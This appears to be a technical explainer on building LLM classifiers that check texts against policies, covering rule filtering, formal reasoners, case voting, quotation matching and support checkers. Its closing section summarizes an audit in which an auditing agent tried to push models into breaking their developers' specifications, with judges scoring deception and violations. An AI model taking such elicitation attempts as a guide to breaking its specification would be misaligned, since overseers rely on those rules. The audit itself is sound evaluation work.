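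The filter's mistakes may overlap with the model's as well. If the model alone would catch 90% of violations, and the filter drops the relevant rule for 3% of them, combined recall lies between 87% and 90%. It stays at 90% if the filter drops rules only for violations the model would have missed anyway. An operator can avoid these assumptions by running the same labelled texts with and without the filter.

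### Relevant detail and irrelevant rules

Adding exploit code to a prompt made models invent more details in the intrusion-detection study by Di Filippo and colleagues, which suggests keeping prompts short. Results from ModerationBench, the set of 4,000 Bluesky posts that Majumdar and colleagues published in September 2026, show that cutting can go too far. They divided Bluesky's policy into three parts and tested models with different combinations:

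- **Labels:** 11 definitions, such as what counts as a threat, in 242 words.
- **Rationale:** 88 statements of principle and protected expression, in 1,574 words.
- **Details:** 78 statements of what each label covers and excludes, in 1,198 words.

With only the labels, models flagged far more random posts than human annotators did. Adding the details roughly halved flagging rates and raised F1 by up to 25%. The size of the F1 gain is uncertain, because only about 27 of the 1,000 random posts broke the policy. The added text slowed Gemma 4 modestly, from about 61 posts with images per minute to about 49.

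Yet the models appeared to use only part of the policy. When asked to support their decisions with excerpts, Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% of the 177 rules and Qwen3.5 never cited 47.5%. Both models left the same 40.1% of the rules uncited.

These results are compatible because the details define the limits of rules that a post might break, while many of the uncited rules may have been irrelevant to the posts in the test. An operator should therefore remove rules that cannot apply, but keep the definitions and exceptions of those that remain. For Rule A, that means keeping a sentence that says reports of past returns are not promises. Adding the rationale to a prompt that already had the details slightly increased flagging.

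A rule that the models did not cite may still be useful, because they gave excerpts only for posts that Bluesky had already moderated, and rules about other kinds of content had little chance to appear. Exceptions can also decide a verdict. When Gemma 4 called a post rude and Qwen3.5 called it safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions. Majumdar and colleagues did not test a prompt containing only the rules relevant to each post, so their results support detailed rules more directly than they support filtering. They measured verdicts and citations but did not check whether the models' descriptions of the posts were true.

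### Drafting rules for a model

In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), former heads of safety teams at OpenAI and Facebook, advise on how to write that detail. They recommend defining each key term once and using it consistently. They found that without a definition of protected groups, for example, a model might overlook gender or protect people who share a hobby. They also recommend splitting broad categories into narrow ones and listing what each category excludes before what it includes, because most texts will fall outside the category.

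A version of Rule A in this style might read:

> A promise of future returns is a statement that an investment will pay a return, such as "will pay 5%". It does not include a report of past payments, such as "has paid 5%".

Willner and Chakrabarti also put common and permitted categories near the top of a policy, because they found that models tend to assign a text to the first category that fits. The order matters less when the model judges each rule in a separate call. All of this advice comes from experience with GPT-4-generation models, and the article gives no measurements. They concede that policies written this way can be repetitive and hard for people to read.

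In their later paper *CoPE* (2025), Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues tested draft policies by having an LLM reword each one without changing its meaning. A GPT-4-based tool then labelled the same texts under both versions, and people reviewed the texts on which the labels differed. The team revised the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9.

Suppose an advertisement says that a bond "aims to pay 5%". The tool might flag it under "must not promise future returns" but pass it under "must not guarantee gains to come". The operator then has to decide whether a target return counts as a promise and write the answer into Rule A. The test finds ambiguity more reliably than error, because if the tool makes the same mistake under both wordings, the labels match and nobody reviews the text at that stage.

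### Rules that change other rules

Judging rules separately works only if the operator has recorded how they affect one another. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RuleSafe-VL*, tested which part of this reasoning fails. They split public moderation policies into 93 single rules and 92 relations between them, and collected 2,166 cases that paired an image with text. The relations were of four types:

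- **Override:** one rule cancels another, as an exception cancels a ban.
- **Gating:** one rule applies only if another condition holds.
- **Threshold:** one rule makes another stricter or looser.
- **Independent:** both rules matter, but neither affects the other.

Ten models worked on four tasks. The scores below are F1 averaged over the possible answers, out of 100, and the best model differs from task to task:

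| Task | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Identify which rules a case triggers | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Identify how the rules relate | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Decide whether there is enough information | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Decide once the missing context is supplied | 67.1 | 91.5 |

Lu and colleagues call the relations between rules the main bottleneck. That is true of the open general-purpose models, which scored 44 to 63 on the first task but only 20 to 37 on the second. The best models trailed the experts by 22 to 24 points on every task, so no single stage stands out as their bottleneck. Models also struggled to stay consistent when a case came with several versions of the missing context, such as a medical purpose or an audience of children. No model got every version right in more than 35.4% of cases, while the experts did so in 84.2%.

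Six of the seven open and safety-trained models scored zero on recognising independent rules. Rules A and B, for example, are independent because a risk warning does not excuse a promise of future returns. A model that wrongly links them could treat the warning as an exception and pass an advertisement that breaks Rule A.

Giving the models the separated rules and their relations helped little. Scores for deciding whether there was enough information changed by −3.8 to +5.5 points. The models still had to combine the rules themselves, so the experiment did not test combining them in code. Identifying the relations requires only the policy, not the case, so people can do it once, check the result and store it. Lu and colleagues scored the models' answers against expert labels and did not measure invented evidence in rationales.

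*GraphCompliance* (Chung, Ko and colleagues, 2025) stores such relations as a graph, a network of linked items. Each rule has fields for its subject, condition, requirement and scope, and is linked to the definitions and exceptions that affect it. A second graph records the people, events and relationships in the text under review.

One of their examples shows why the links matter. A company deletes an audit record after 36 hours, and a general rule requires it to delete controlled records within 24 hours. If a search retrieves only this rule, the company appears to have violated it. But a linked exception excludes "Class R" records, and a linked definition places audit records in that class, so the general rule does not apply. If a filter selects a rule without its exceptions, even a model that reads the selected text correctly will return a false violation.

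Chung and colleagues also varied how many candidate rules their system received, which is the closest available test of how strict a filter should be. They report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for chance:

| Dataset | 1 rule | 3 rules | 5 rules | 10 rules | 20 rules | All rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU2UK | 0.713 | 0.744 | 0.787 | 0.802 | 0.802 | 0.798 |
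| CONTRACT | 0.743 | 0.793 | 0.793 | 0.793 | 0.723 | 0.723 |

A single rule was too few on both datasets. Supplying all the rules made almost no difference on EU2UK but clearly hurt performance on CONTRACT, so operators have to find the best number by testing on their own material. The EU2UK task is to decide whether a British law implements an EU directive, and the CONTRACT task is to decide whether a clause conflicts with the rest of a contract, so neither is quite a compliance task.

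In GraphCompliance, a small trained model makes the final decision, and LLMs only help build the graphs. GPT-5 scored lower with rules from the same search (0.744 on EU2UK and 0.698 on CONTRACT), but it was given one example, while GraphCompliance was trained on labelled data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the graphs.

*Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning* (2026) cites Colombo's observation, from work on Italian legislation, that graphs give LLMs the structured legal information they need to avoid hallucinations. Chung and colleagues did not test this, but they did convert texts into graphs and back five times. The reconstructed descriptions of situations still resembled the originals (similarity 0.854, down from 0.891 after the first round). They acknowledge that this does not rule out systematic errors. A fact the LLM invented in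 the first conversion could survive every later round and look stable.

### Facts from the model, logic from a program

Besides combining the verdicts, a program can apply the rule itself. In *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) had LLMs extract facts from a text, then passed those facts to a formal reasoner, a program that always draws the same conclusion from the same facts.

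One task was to recognise hearsay, which US evidence law defines as an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Suppose Arthur told Bill, in English, that he thought Mary had robbed a bank, and a lawyer uses the statement to prove that Arthur knew English. The model should identify the statement as made out of court but not offered to prove Mary's guilt. The reasoner then concludes that the statement is not hearsay.

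The other tasks were to decide whether a scientific text applies a method to a given problem, and whether a claim follows from the entry criteria of a clinical trial. The table gives averages for 11 models over all three tasks:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 85.3% | 69.0% | 75.2% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 85.7% | 68.2% | 74.1% |
| Extracted facts, model decides | 77.7% | 71.2% | 70.1% |
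| Extracted facts, reasoner decides | 79.4% | 84.7% | 79.8% |

Splitting the task into facts raised F1 only when the reasoner applied the rule, and lowered it when the model still made the decision. This supports combining answers in code. The largest gain over the prompt with examples was 7.3 points, on the scientific task. The gains on the other two tasks were small enough to be chance, and on hearsay, step-by-step reasoning did slightly better than the reasoner.

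Invented evidence may have contributed to the fall in precision. The reasoner makes no logical errors, so if the formal rule matches the labels, every false positive must depend on at least one wrong fact. Sadowski and Chudziak did not count how many of those facts were invented and how many were poor judgments.

Asking for more facts can worsen results. When the models also had to judge the opposite of each fact, such as whether a statement was made in court as well as out of court, average F1 fell from 79.8% to 74.8%. Errors add up even with few questions. If a rule has five conditions and the model judges each correctly 95% of the time, independently, it gets all five right only 77% of the time.

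The method also needs a rule that fully determines the answer. Sadowski and Chudziak tried it on diagnosing respiratory infections, where the same symptoms can fit several illnesses. Its F1 was 0.145, compared with 0.979 for a prompt with examples. By the same logic, it suits "must state that capital is at risk" better than "must be fair to investors".

Meta relies even more on programs in a system that classifies its own data fields rather than users' posts. Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) describes fixed rules that handle about 85% of requests and an LLM that handles the 15% that are new or ambiguous. An LLM decision takes roughly 400 times as much computing power as applying the fixed rules, so the LLM still accounts for almost 99% of the total computing power.

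Each result contains a category, a confidence score, the matching rule (if any), a trace of the evidence, and the versions of the context, rules and prompt used to produce it, so Meta's engineers could reconstruct an old decision without running the LLM again. For the savings advertisement, the record might include version 3 of Rule B and the answer "no warning found". If the operator later changed the rule, a reviewer could still see which wording had applied.

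The record also helps trace errors to missing context. The system wrongly treated a field called "age" as personal data when it held the lifetime of a stored file. Rewording the prompt did not fix this reliably, but adding the relevant code and the origin of the data did. Meta gives the model a short brief with evidence for and against each category, rather than all the available context, and removes any existing privacy label so that the model cannot copy it.

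When the LLM's decisions follow a stable pattern, the system proposes a new fixed rule. Engineers test it on labelled cases and then run it on live requests without affecting the results. A person must approve any rule that could change how Meta protects sensitive data. In one test, a broad rule handled more requests but missed more items in a sensitive category, and the team narrowed it before release.

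A fixed rule produces no free-form rationale, so it cannot invent a quotation, although it can still be wrong. This prevents invented evidence in most of Meta's decisions, but does not show how often the LLM invents evidence in the rest. Meta reports that better context improved accuracy much more than better prompts did, but published no figures for either.

### Training on policies that contradict one another

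A developer can also train a model to follow the rules more closely instead of structuring them. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE, a model with 9 billion parameters, on texts whose correct label changes with the policy. For example, the savings advertisement would comply with Rule A but violate a policy that bans any mention of returns, so a model that has only learned what bad advertisements look like will get one of the two labels wrong.

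The team wrote a moderate policy for each of seven subjects, including hate speech and drug sales, and then four stricter or looser versions. For some subjects, they also changed individual definitions, such as which groups a hate speech policy protects, producing about 15 to 25 policies per subject. They limited the policies to information stated in the text and left out questions of truth or intent.

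CoPE had an F1 of 91% for hate speech on texts and policies held out from training, compared with 87% for GPT-4o, a much larger but now outdated model. For harassment, CoPE scored 73% and GPT-4o 30%. The same team wrote the training and test policies in the same way, which probably favoured CoPE. On Ethos, a hate speech dataset from outside the team, the two models tied at 84%.

These scores show that CoPE's verdicts are accurate across different policies, which is useful because other models often ignore the rule they receive. The scores do not show whether CoPE invents less evidence, since it outputs only a 0 or a 1, with no rationale to check.

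### Letting similar cases decide

A classifier can also work from past decisions. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaseLaw, a system built at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. A trained model first summarises a post and copies out the phrases most likely to break the rules. The system then finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 labelled cases.

Each of these cases has its own similarity threshold and votes for its label only if the new post meets that threshold. The label with the most votes wins, and if no case votes, the post goes to a human reviewer. Suppose the library contains "Earn a guaranteed 5%", labelled as a violation of Rule A, and "Returned 4% last year", labelled as compliant. The savings advertisement should match the second more closely.

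The test used 50,000 posts about antagonism between men and women, which experts had sorted into four levels of risk. A policy change then altered the labels of 10,000 posts. The table gives precision and recall averaged over the four levels:

| Method | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |
| LLM with retrieved cases (Class-RAG) | 79.5% / 78.6% | 66.0% / 66.1% |
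| Fine-tuned LLM | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |

CaseLaw adapted without retraining by using new labels for the affected cases in its library, so its lead after the change depends partly on human relabelling. Lu, Li and colleagues warn that the system also needs a library that is accurate, varied, balanced and up to date. If one label is much more common than the others, that label can win votes just because it has more cases.

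Using similar cases as examples in a prompt is a different method, and it worked less well for Majumdar and colleagues. When they gave models the ten most similar moderated posts for each label, the models flagged too many posts, often for rudeness. Typical examples of each label worked better, giving Gemini 3.5 an F1 of 0.59, about the same as its 0.60 with written rules. But the examples made labelling 2.7 times as expensive for Gemini 3.5 and 32 times as expensive for GPT-5.6.

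CaseLaw's verdict comes from a vote, so no model writes a rationale to justify it, and a reviewer can look up the past cases that decided the outcome. The summary of the post could still contain invented evidence. Lu, Li and colleagues tested whether repeated summaries led to the same cases, and the five closest were the same in all five runs. This test would not catch a false statement that appears in every summary.

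The experiments covered only rules that prohibit content, and rules that require content may be harder for this method. Two long advertisements that differ only in whether they contain "Your capital is at risk" are very similar overall, so an advertisement without the warning could match a compliant case and pass. For a rule like Rule B, asking directly whether the warning is present is probably safer than comparing whole texts.

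## Checking the model's evidence against the source text

Even with well-chosen rules, a classifier can report a promise that the savings advertisement does not make. The operator can check each finding (a factual statement in the rationale, such as "the advertisement warns that capital is at risk") before it affects the verdict. Code can easily check whether a quotation exists and where it comes from. Another model or a person has to judge whether the quotation supports the finding, and that judgment is much less reliable.

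### Asking for quotations that code can check

The prompt should require a verbatim quotation for every finding, in its own field of the output so that a script can check it. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave three AI tools 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern. The tools built a database with one row per article, each with a supporting quotation and its page number, and a script checked every row. When the same tools wrote essays about the articles, a researcher had to find and check the quotations by hand.

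OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, together supplied 201 quotations for the database, all word for word. Google's NotebookLM altered the wording in 7 of its 101. Page numbers were less reliable. NotebookLM gave the wrong page for 52 of its 94 accurate quotations, and Claude Code did so for 3 of its 101.

An operator could ask the model for character positions instead of page numbers. In the savings advertisement, "has paid 5%" occupies characters 18 to 28. But models process text as tokens and often miscount characters, so it is safer for code to find the quotation and record its position. The operator could also number the sentences and have the model return a number. Code then copies that sentence, so the model can't alter its wording, though it can still pick the wrong sentence.

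Quotations make a rationale easier to check, but they may not improve the verdict. Sadhu and colleagues found that telling models to copy out the relevant clause of the rule first did not improve accuracy.

### Matching the quotation to the text

Before comparing a quotation with the text, code should remove harmless differences, a step known as normalisation. It can convert both to lower case, collapse repeated spaces, and rejoin words split by a line break. The script that Al Kalbani and colleagues used ignored hyphenation, line numbering and spacing, and tried three ways of extracting text from each PDF. Too much normalisation hides real differences. For example, stripping all punctuation turns both "5.0%" and "50%" into "50".

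Exact matching accepts only identical text after normalisation. Approximate matching accepts small differences, often using a similarity score such as:

similarity = 1 − d / L

Here d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other, and L is the length of the longer string.

A similarity threshold can accept or reject the same invention depending on how much accurate text the model quotes around it. Suppose the model changes "has paid" to "will pay" in the sentence "Our savings bond has paid 5% a year since 2019." If it quotes the whole sentence, the change takes 6 edits in 47 characters, so the similarity is 87% and the quotation passes a threshold of 85%. If it quotes only "will pay 5%", the similarity to "has paid 5%" is 45% and the quotation fails.

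Exact matching is the better default for clean text, and it would probably reject few genuine quotations from strong models, since Codex and Claude Code had perfect scores. Scanned documents may need approximate matching because they contain recognition errors. The operator can choose a threshold by scoring samples of genuine quotations with such errors and deliberately altered ones, then taking the value that best separates the two groups. Code should still reject any match in which a number, a verb or a word such as "not" has changed.

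Very short quotations prove little. For example, "5%" appears in the advertisement but would fit almost any claim about returns. Requiring the model to quote whole sentences helps, and also keeps words such as "avoid" that can reverse the meaning of a phrase.

Code must search for each quotation only in the document the model attributes it to, whether that is the advertisement or the rule, because the prompt may also contain examples such as "Guaranteed 5% every year!" In an essay it wrote, NotebookLM attributed a sentence to a published article when the words came from a referee's comment on the manuscript.

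### A citation filter for court judgments

The best measurement of these checks comes from Italian tax law. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, used DeepSeek V3 to extract the legal issues in court judgments, along with the laws, cases and principles that the judge relied on to decide them. A filter then looked for each citation in the judgment. For laws, cases and administrative documents, it tried three methods in turn and kept the citation if any of them succeeded:

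1. **Text:** it searched for the citation after converting everything to lower case and removing spaces and punctuation.
2. **Identifier:** a parser converted citations in both texts to standard identifiers, so that two abbreviations of the same law would match.
3. **Number and year:** it searched for the document's number, then for the year within 100 characters of it.

Two experts in tax law checked the 264 citations that the model had extracted from 50 judgments:

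| | Invented | Genuine | Total | Share invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 31 | 233 | 264 | 11.7% |
| Removed | 29 | 7 | 36 | 80.6% |
| After the filter | 2 | 226 | 228 | 0.9% |

The filter removed nearly all the invented citations, along with 3% of the genuine ones. After filtering, the 95% interval for the share of citations that were invented was 0% to 2.3%. The two invented citations it missed were both court decisions whose number and year appeared in the judgment, but the model had named the wrong court. The number-and-year method cannot catch this error because it doesn't check the court's name.

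Most of the invented citations were legal principles. The model invented 20 of the 29 principles it listed (69%), but only 11 of the 235 other citations (4.7%). Code can look up a law by its number and date, but a principle such as proportionality has no identifier and can appear under several names. It is also unclear what counts as a principle. DeepSeek V3 listed "fiscal residence" as one, although it is an ordinary legal concept.

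Of the 20 invented principles, 12 were phrases that appeared in the judgment but were not legal principles, so string matching alone would have accepted them. The experts therefore compiled a list of 182 recognised principles and their variants, and the filter kept a principle only if it appeared in both the judgment and the list. An operator could write a similar list of accepted risk warnings for Rule B, such as "capital is at risk" and "you may lose money". Any valid warning missing from the list would produce a false violation, so such a list suits rules that prescribe fixed wording.

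If those 12 phrases count as misclassified instead of invented, only 19 of the 264 citations (7.2%) were missing from the judgments. The results also come from one model and one branch of law, and the filter checks only whether a citation exists. When the model explained why the judge had cited a source, the experts found the explanation faithful about 80% of the time.

### Testing whether the passage supports the finding

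"Talk to an adviser before you invest" is in the advertisement, so it passes every check described so far. It fails only when someone asks whether it warns that capital is at risk. The table applies the checks to both errors in the running example, the false violation of Rule A and the false compliance with Rule B:

| Finding | Quotation | In the advertisement? | Supports the finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
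| Promises future returns (Rule A) | "guaranteed 5%" | No | Not tested |
| Promises future returns (Rule A) | "has paid 5% a year since 2019" | Yes | No |
| Warns that capital is at risk (Rule B) | "Talk to an adviser before you invest" | Yes | No |

An entailment model can perform the support test by estimating whether a statement follows from a passage. A separate LLM call can also do this, and should be given the passage, its surrounding sentences and the finding, but not the original verdict. *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026), an entry in a competition on checking scientific citations, distinguishes direct support from partial overstatement, topical relatedness and irrelevance. Only direct support should pass the test. On this scale, "promises 5%" overstates "has paid 5%", and the advice to see an adviser is only topically related to risk.

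Real sources that fail to support a claim are common. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, tested models from the GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.7 families on difficult questions about law, research, medicine and coding. Outside coding, the models had to cite sources, and an LLM judge looked up each source and compared it with the claim. These are the failure rates on research questions:

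| Model | Reference failure | Content unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Web search fixed most of the bad references, but many claims still went beyond what their sources supported. A classifier would probably make fewer of these errors because it has the whole text in its prompt, whereas the models in this test relied on memory or search results and could not open PDF files from the links they found. The judge also made mistakes, agreeing with human annotators on 88% of decisions about content.

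Newer models still have the problem. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave Codex and Claude Code the full articles. Of the 84 articles that mention the Spanish plume only in passing, Codex classified 79% as discussing it substantially, and Claude Code classified 40% that way. All the quotations in the databases the two tools produced were real. Some of these errors may be differences of judgment, since the reference labels came from a single earlier review. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), GPT-5.5 gave the most relevant answers to scientific questions but scored only 0.417 for citation faithfulness, compared with 0.758 for a pipeline designed to correct citations.

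### Choosing a checker and a threshold

Automatic support tests make many mistakes of their own. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, compared five checkers with human labels on 208 pairs of claims and passages:

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
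| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa entailment model | 25% | 97% |

A strict checker rejects much of the genuine evidence, while a lenient one accepts almost half of the unsupported claims. The measured share of unsupported citations in a single set of AI-written answers ranged from about 3% to 18%, depending on the checker. The scores in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* came from the RAGAS method, so GPT-5.5's low score may partly reflect a strict checker.

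Most of the difference comes from the threshold each checker uses to count a claim as supported. The three checkers that give a continuous score separated supported from unsupported claims about equally well (AUC of 0.87 to 0.90). An operator can therefore use a small, cheap model and focus on setting its threshold.

Goo and colleagues set the threshold with a method called split conformal prediction. The operator collects n findings that people have labelled unsupported, sorts their support scores from lowest to highest, and flags any new finding that scores no higher than the kth:

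k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and α is the share of unsupported findings the operator is willing to miss. With 99 labelled findings and an α of 0.1, k is 90, so the threshold is the 90th lowest score. The method then catches at least 90% of unsupported findings on average.

This guarantee holds only if new findings resemble the labelled ones. A threshold set to catch 90% of easy cases, where the passage came from an unrelated part of the same paper, caught only 37% of cases where the passage was on topic but didn't support the claim. "Talk to an adviser" is one of these harder cases, so the labelled sample should include many like it. The checker also has to read the whole passage. Goo and colleagues warn that reading only the beginning makes the unsupported rate look several times higher.

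### What a failed check should do

When a finding fails a check, the operator can drop it, ask the model again, or return "cannot decide". A failed check shows that the evidence is bad, but not that the opposite verdict is right. Suppose an advertisement offers "a guaranteed return of 5%" and the model quotes it as "guaranteed 5%". Exact matching rejects the quotation. If the code then drops the finding and returns compliance, it misses a real violation of Rule A.

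Dropping works better for a citation database like that of Piccioli and colleagues, where losing 3% of genuine entries does little harm. In a classifier, one dropped finding can reverse the verdict.

When a quotation fails the check, asking again gives the model a chance to correct a copying error. The new prompt should identify the failed quotation and allow the answer "none found", so that the model doesn't have to produce a replacement. More retries increase the risk that an unsupported finding passes by luck. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of getting such a finding through the checks, the chance that at least one of three attempts does so is about 27%. A sensible limit is one retry, followed by abstention if it also fails.

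Code can also look for better evidence. In the system built by Goo and colleagues, a program ranks the other available passages by the words they share with the claim, and the checker then tests the top one. On questions with a known supporting passage, this ranking put that passage first 69% of the time. The test is essential because a passage that contradicts a claim can share as many words with it as one that supports it. If no passage passes, the system marks the claim for human review without deleting it. Most of the claims that were really unsupported had no better passage available. Other repair methods have also had limited success. For example, the corrective steps in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* brought no statistically significant gain in citation faithfulness.

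### Forbidding inference

An operator can also instruct the model not to draw inferences. *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this in MAP-V, a browser extension that hides social media posts according to rules written by each user. One model describes the images in a post, and another decides whether to block it. The second model's prompt requires it to cite only actual text or visible features, and forbids blocking a post because of implied intent or background associations.

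The test used 473 deliberately confusing posts, of which 92 should have been blocked:

| System | Wrongly blocked | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only LLM | 202 | 24 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| MAP-V | 52 | 12 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| MAP-V without images | 6 | 79 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Single model with images | 324 | 12 | 0.20 | 0.87 |

MAP-V wrongly blocked 74% fewer posts than the text-only model, but it also had images and divided the work between several models. No variant removed only the instruction against inference, so its separate effect is unknown. In the closest comparison, where both systems saw only text, MAP-V blocked 19 posts and the text-only LLM blocked 270. A model forbidden to infer would be expected to block fewer posts, but the two systems also had different prompts and structures. The low recall shows that such caution can lead a system to miss violations when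 there is little visible evidence.

The model did not always follow the instruction. Under a rule against online flame wars, it blocked a post that complained about flame wars over the film *Barbie*, mistaking a mention of flame wars for participation in one. It correctly blocked a couple's food video as a hidden advertisement, but the published explanation relies on "implicit product placement", which is an inference about intent. The reference labels were also uncertain, since the two annotators initially agreed only modestly (Cohen's κ of 0.30).

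### Findings that need several passages

A ban on inference would also reject some correct findings. *FECT* (Shin, Matharu and colleagues, 2025) studied AI-written claims about call-centre conversations, such as "The customer chose the plan for specific dentist coverage". Two of the customer's messages support this whole claim only when read together. In the first, the customer confirms wanting to use a specific dentist, and in the later one, the customer asks to go ahead with the change of plan.

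Annotators checked such claims by splitting them into parts. They looked for explicit mentions of concrete things such as the plan and the dentist, then for explicit or implied evidence of interpretations such as "chose". Finally, they checked the relation between the parts, here whether the dentist was the reason for the choice. A claim counted as factual only if it passed every check.

This procedure raised agreement between two annotators from a κ of 0.28 to 0.58. Agreement reached 0.82 only after the researchers removed claims that people could not agree on, 31 about sentiment and 53 about relations such as cause. The final benchmark has 410 claims about synthetic conversations, 65 of them not factual.

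OpenAI's o1 was the best of 17 models at spotting nonfactual claims, with an F1 of 0.86 when its prompt contained the annotators' steps. Shin and colleagues had adapted this prompt to o1, and some other models did better with a simple one. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, scored 0.83 with the simple prompt and at most 0.80 with the steps. GPT-4.1 nano, one of the small models, never scored above 0.50. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. However, the benchmark leaves out the most ambiguous claims, which a real classifier would face.

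A classifier should be able to give several quotations for each finding. Code can check that each quotation exists, and the support test can then judge them together, with a separate question about whether the source supports the link between them. Without that question, GPT-5's invented complaints procedure would pass the checks, because it joined two accurate facts from a privacy policy.

### Showing that something is absent

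No quotation can show that a document lacks the risk warning that Rule B requires. The operator can instead make the model search the whole document in steps:

1. Split the document into overlapping sections, including footnotes and tables, so that no sentence is lost at a boundary.
2. Ask whether each section contains a warning that capital is at risk, and require a quotation for every "yes".
3. Check that each quotation exists and supports the finding.
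4. Return a violation only if every section has an answer and no quotation passes.

This search leaves a record, unlike a bare statement that the document contains no warning. A reviewer can see that the model answered for every section and can read the passages that came closest to a warning.

The model is more likely to report a warning that isn't there when the document is longer. If it does this in 1% of sections, independently, a document with 40 sections has a 33% chance of at least one false report. If the later checks reject 90% of these reports, the chance that at least one survives falls to about 4%.

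The same checks can reject a genuine warning. Suppose a document contains one warning, the model finds it 95% of the time, and the support test accepts it 90% of the time. The search would miss the warning in about 14% of such documents and return a false violation. A strict checker like GPT-4o, which accepted only 46% of supported claims in the comparison above, would produce many more false violations. When a rule requires a passage such as a warning, the operator should therefore have a person review passages that narrowly failed the checks before returning a violation.

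Piccioli and colleagues found that a single prompt overlooked issues in long judgments, so they used one call to list the issues and another to extract the details of each. The system found 70% to 82% of the issues experts identified, and 4 of the 78 it reported were absent from the judgment. The prompt asked for only the main one or two issues, which explains some of the gap. But a filter that checks what a model reports cannot recover what the model left out. None of these studies compared searching by section with reading the whole document at once, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

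A classifier that reads sections separately can also miss links between them, such as when one section limits a warning in another to certain customers. It should therefore judge all the candidate passages together in a final call.

The savings advertisement is short enough to treat each sentence as a section. The model finds no warning in the first sentence and quotes "Talk to an adviser before you invest" from the second as a warning. That quotation passes string matching but fails the support test, so the code returns a violation of Rule B and lists the rejected sentence as the closest match.

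## Second passes, abstention and human review

A verdict can be wrong even when every quotation in its rationale is real, so many operators add a second pass, another model call that reviews the verdict before anyone acts on it. A second pass can remove many false violations if it doesn't repeat the first call's mistakes. It can catch violations that the first call missed only if it also reads the texts that the first call cleared. Some cases will remain doubtful after both passes, and for these the operator has to decide whether to guess, abstain or ask a person.

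### An audit that rejected most of its own flags

In May 2026, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda published an audit of how well AI models follow their developers' specifications. They split Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, a document of about 30,000 words, into 205 testable statements called tenets, and also split OpenAI's Model Spec into tenets. For each tenet, an auditing agent called Petri spent up to 30 turns of conversation trying to make the model under test break the tenet.

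A judge model then scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on 38 dimensions, such as how concerning it was and whether the model deceived the user unprompted. A score of 5 or more on any of several key dimensions flagged the conversation for a second pass, which had two rounds. In the first round, agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 read the specification and the conversation, then marked each flag as confirmed, borderline or a false positive. In the second round, agents had to decide the borderline cases one way or the other.

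| Specification | Model | Conversations | Flagged | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 205 | 20 | 4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 238 | 20 | 7 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 204 | 25 | 9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 205 | 45 | 15 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 200 | 74 | 30 |
| Anthropic | Gemini 3 Pro | 267 | 73 | 33 |
| Anthropic | GPT-5.2 | 207 | 53 | 31 |
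| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, medium effort | 197 | 20 | 7 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 206 | 25 | 8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 197 | 22 | 10 |
| OpenAI | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 197 | 30 | 11 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, chat version | 197 | 26 | 11 |
| OpenAI | Gemini 3 Pro | 196 | 32 | 12 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, low effort | 197 | 24 | 14 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 197 | 65 | 23 |

The reviewers rejected 329 of the 554 flags (59%). On OpenAI's specification, this second pass lowered GPT-4o's measured violation rate from 33% to 12%. For GPT-5.2 at medium effort, the rate fell from 10% to 4%.

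These counts do not show why the reviewers rejected a flag, and a rejected flag may not involve invented evidence. The judge scored how concerning a conversation was, and a conversation can be concerning without breaking any tenet. The judge may also have described the conversation accurately but applied too strict a standard. Two reviewers can disagree about a case without either of them inventing evidence. For example, in one conversation GPT-5.2 gave crisis advice to a suicidal user even though the company deploying it had banned mental health guidance. The judge recorded a technical breach of the company's instructions but gave the highest possible score for admirable conduct.

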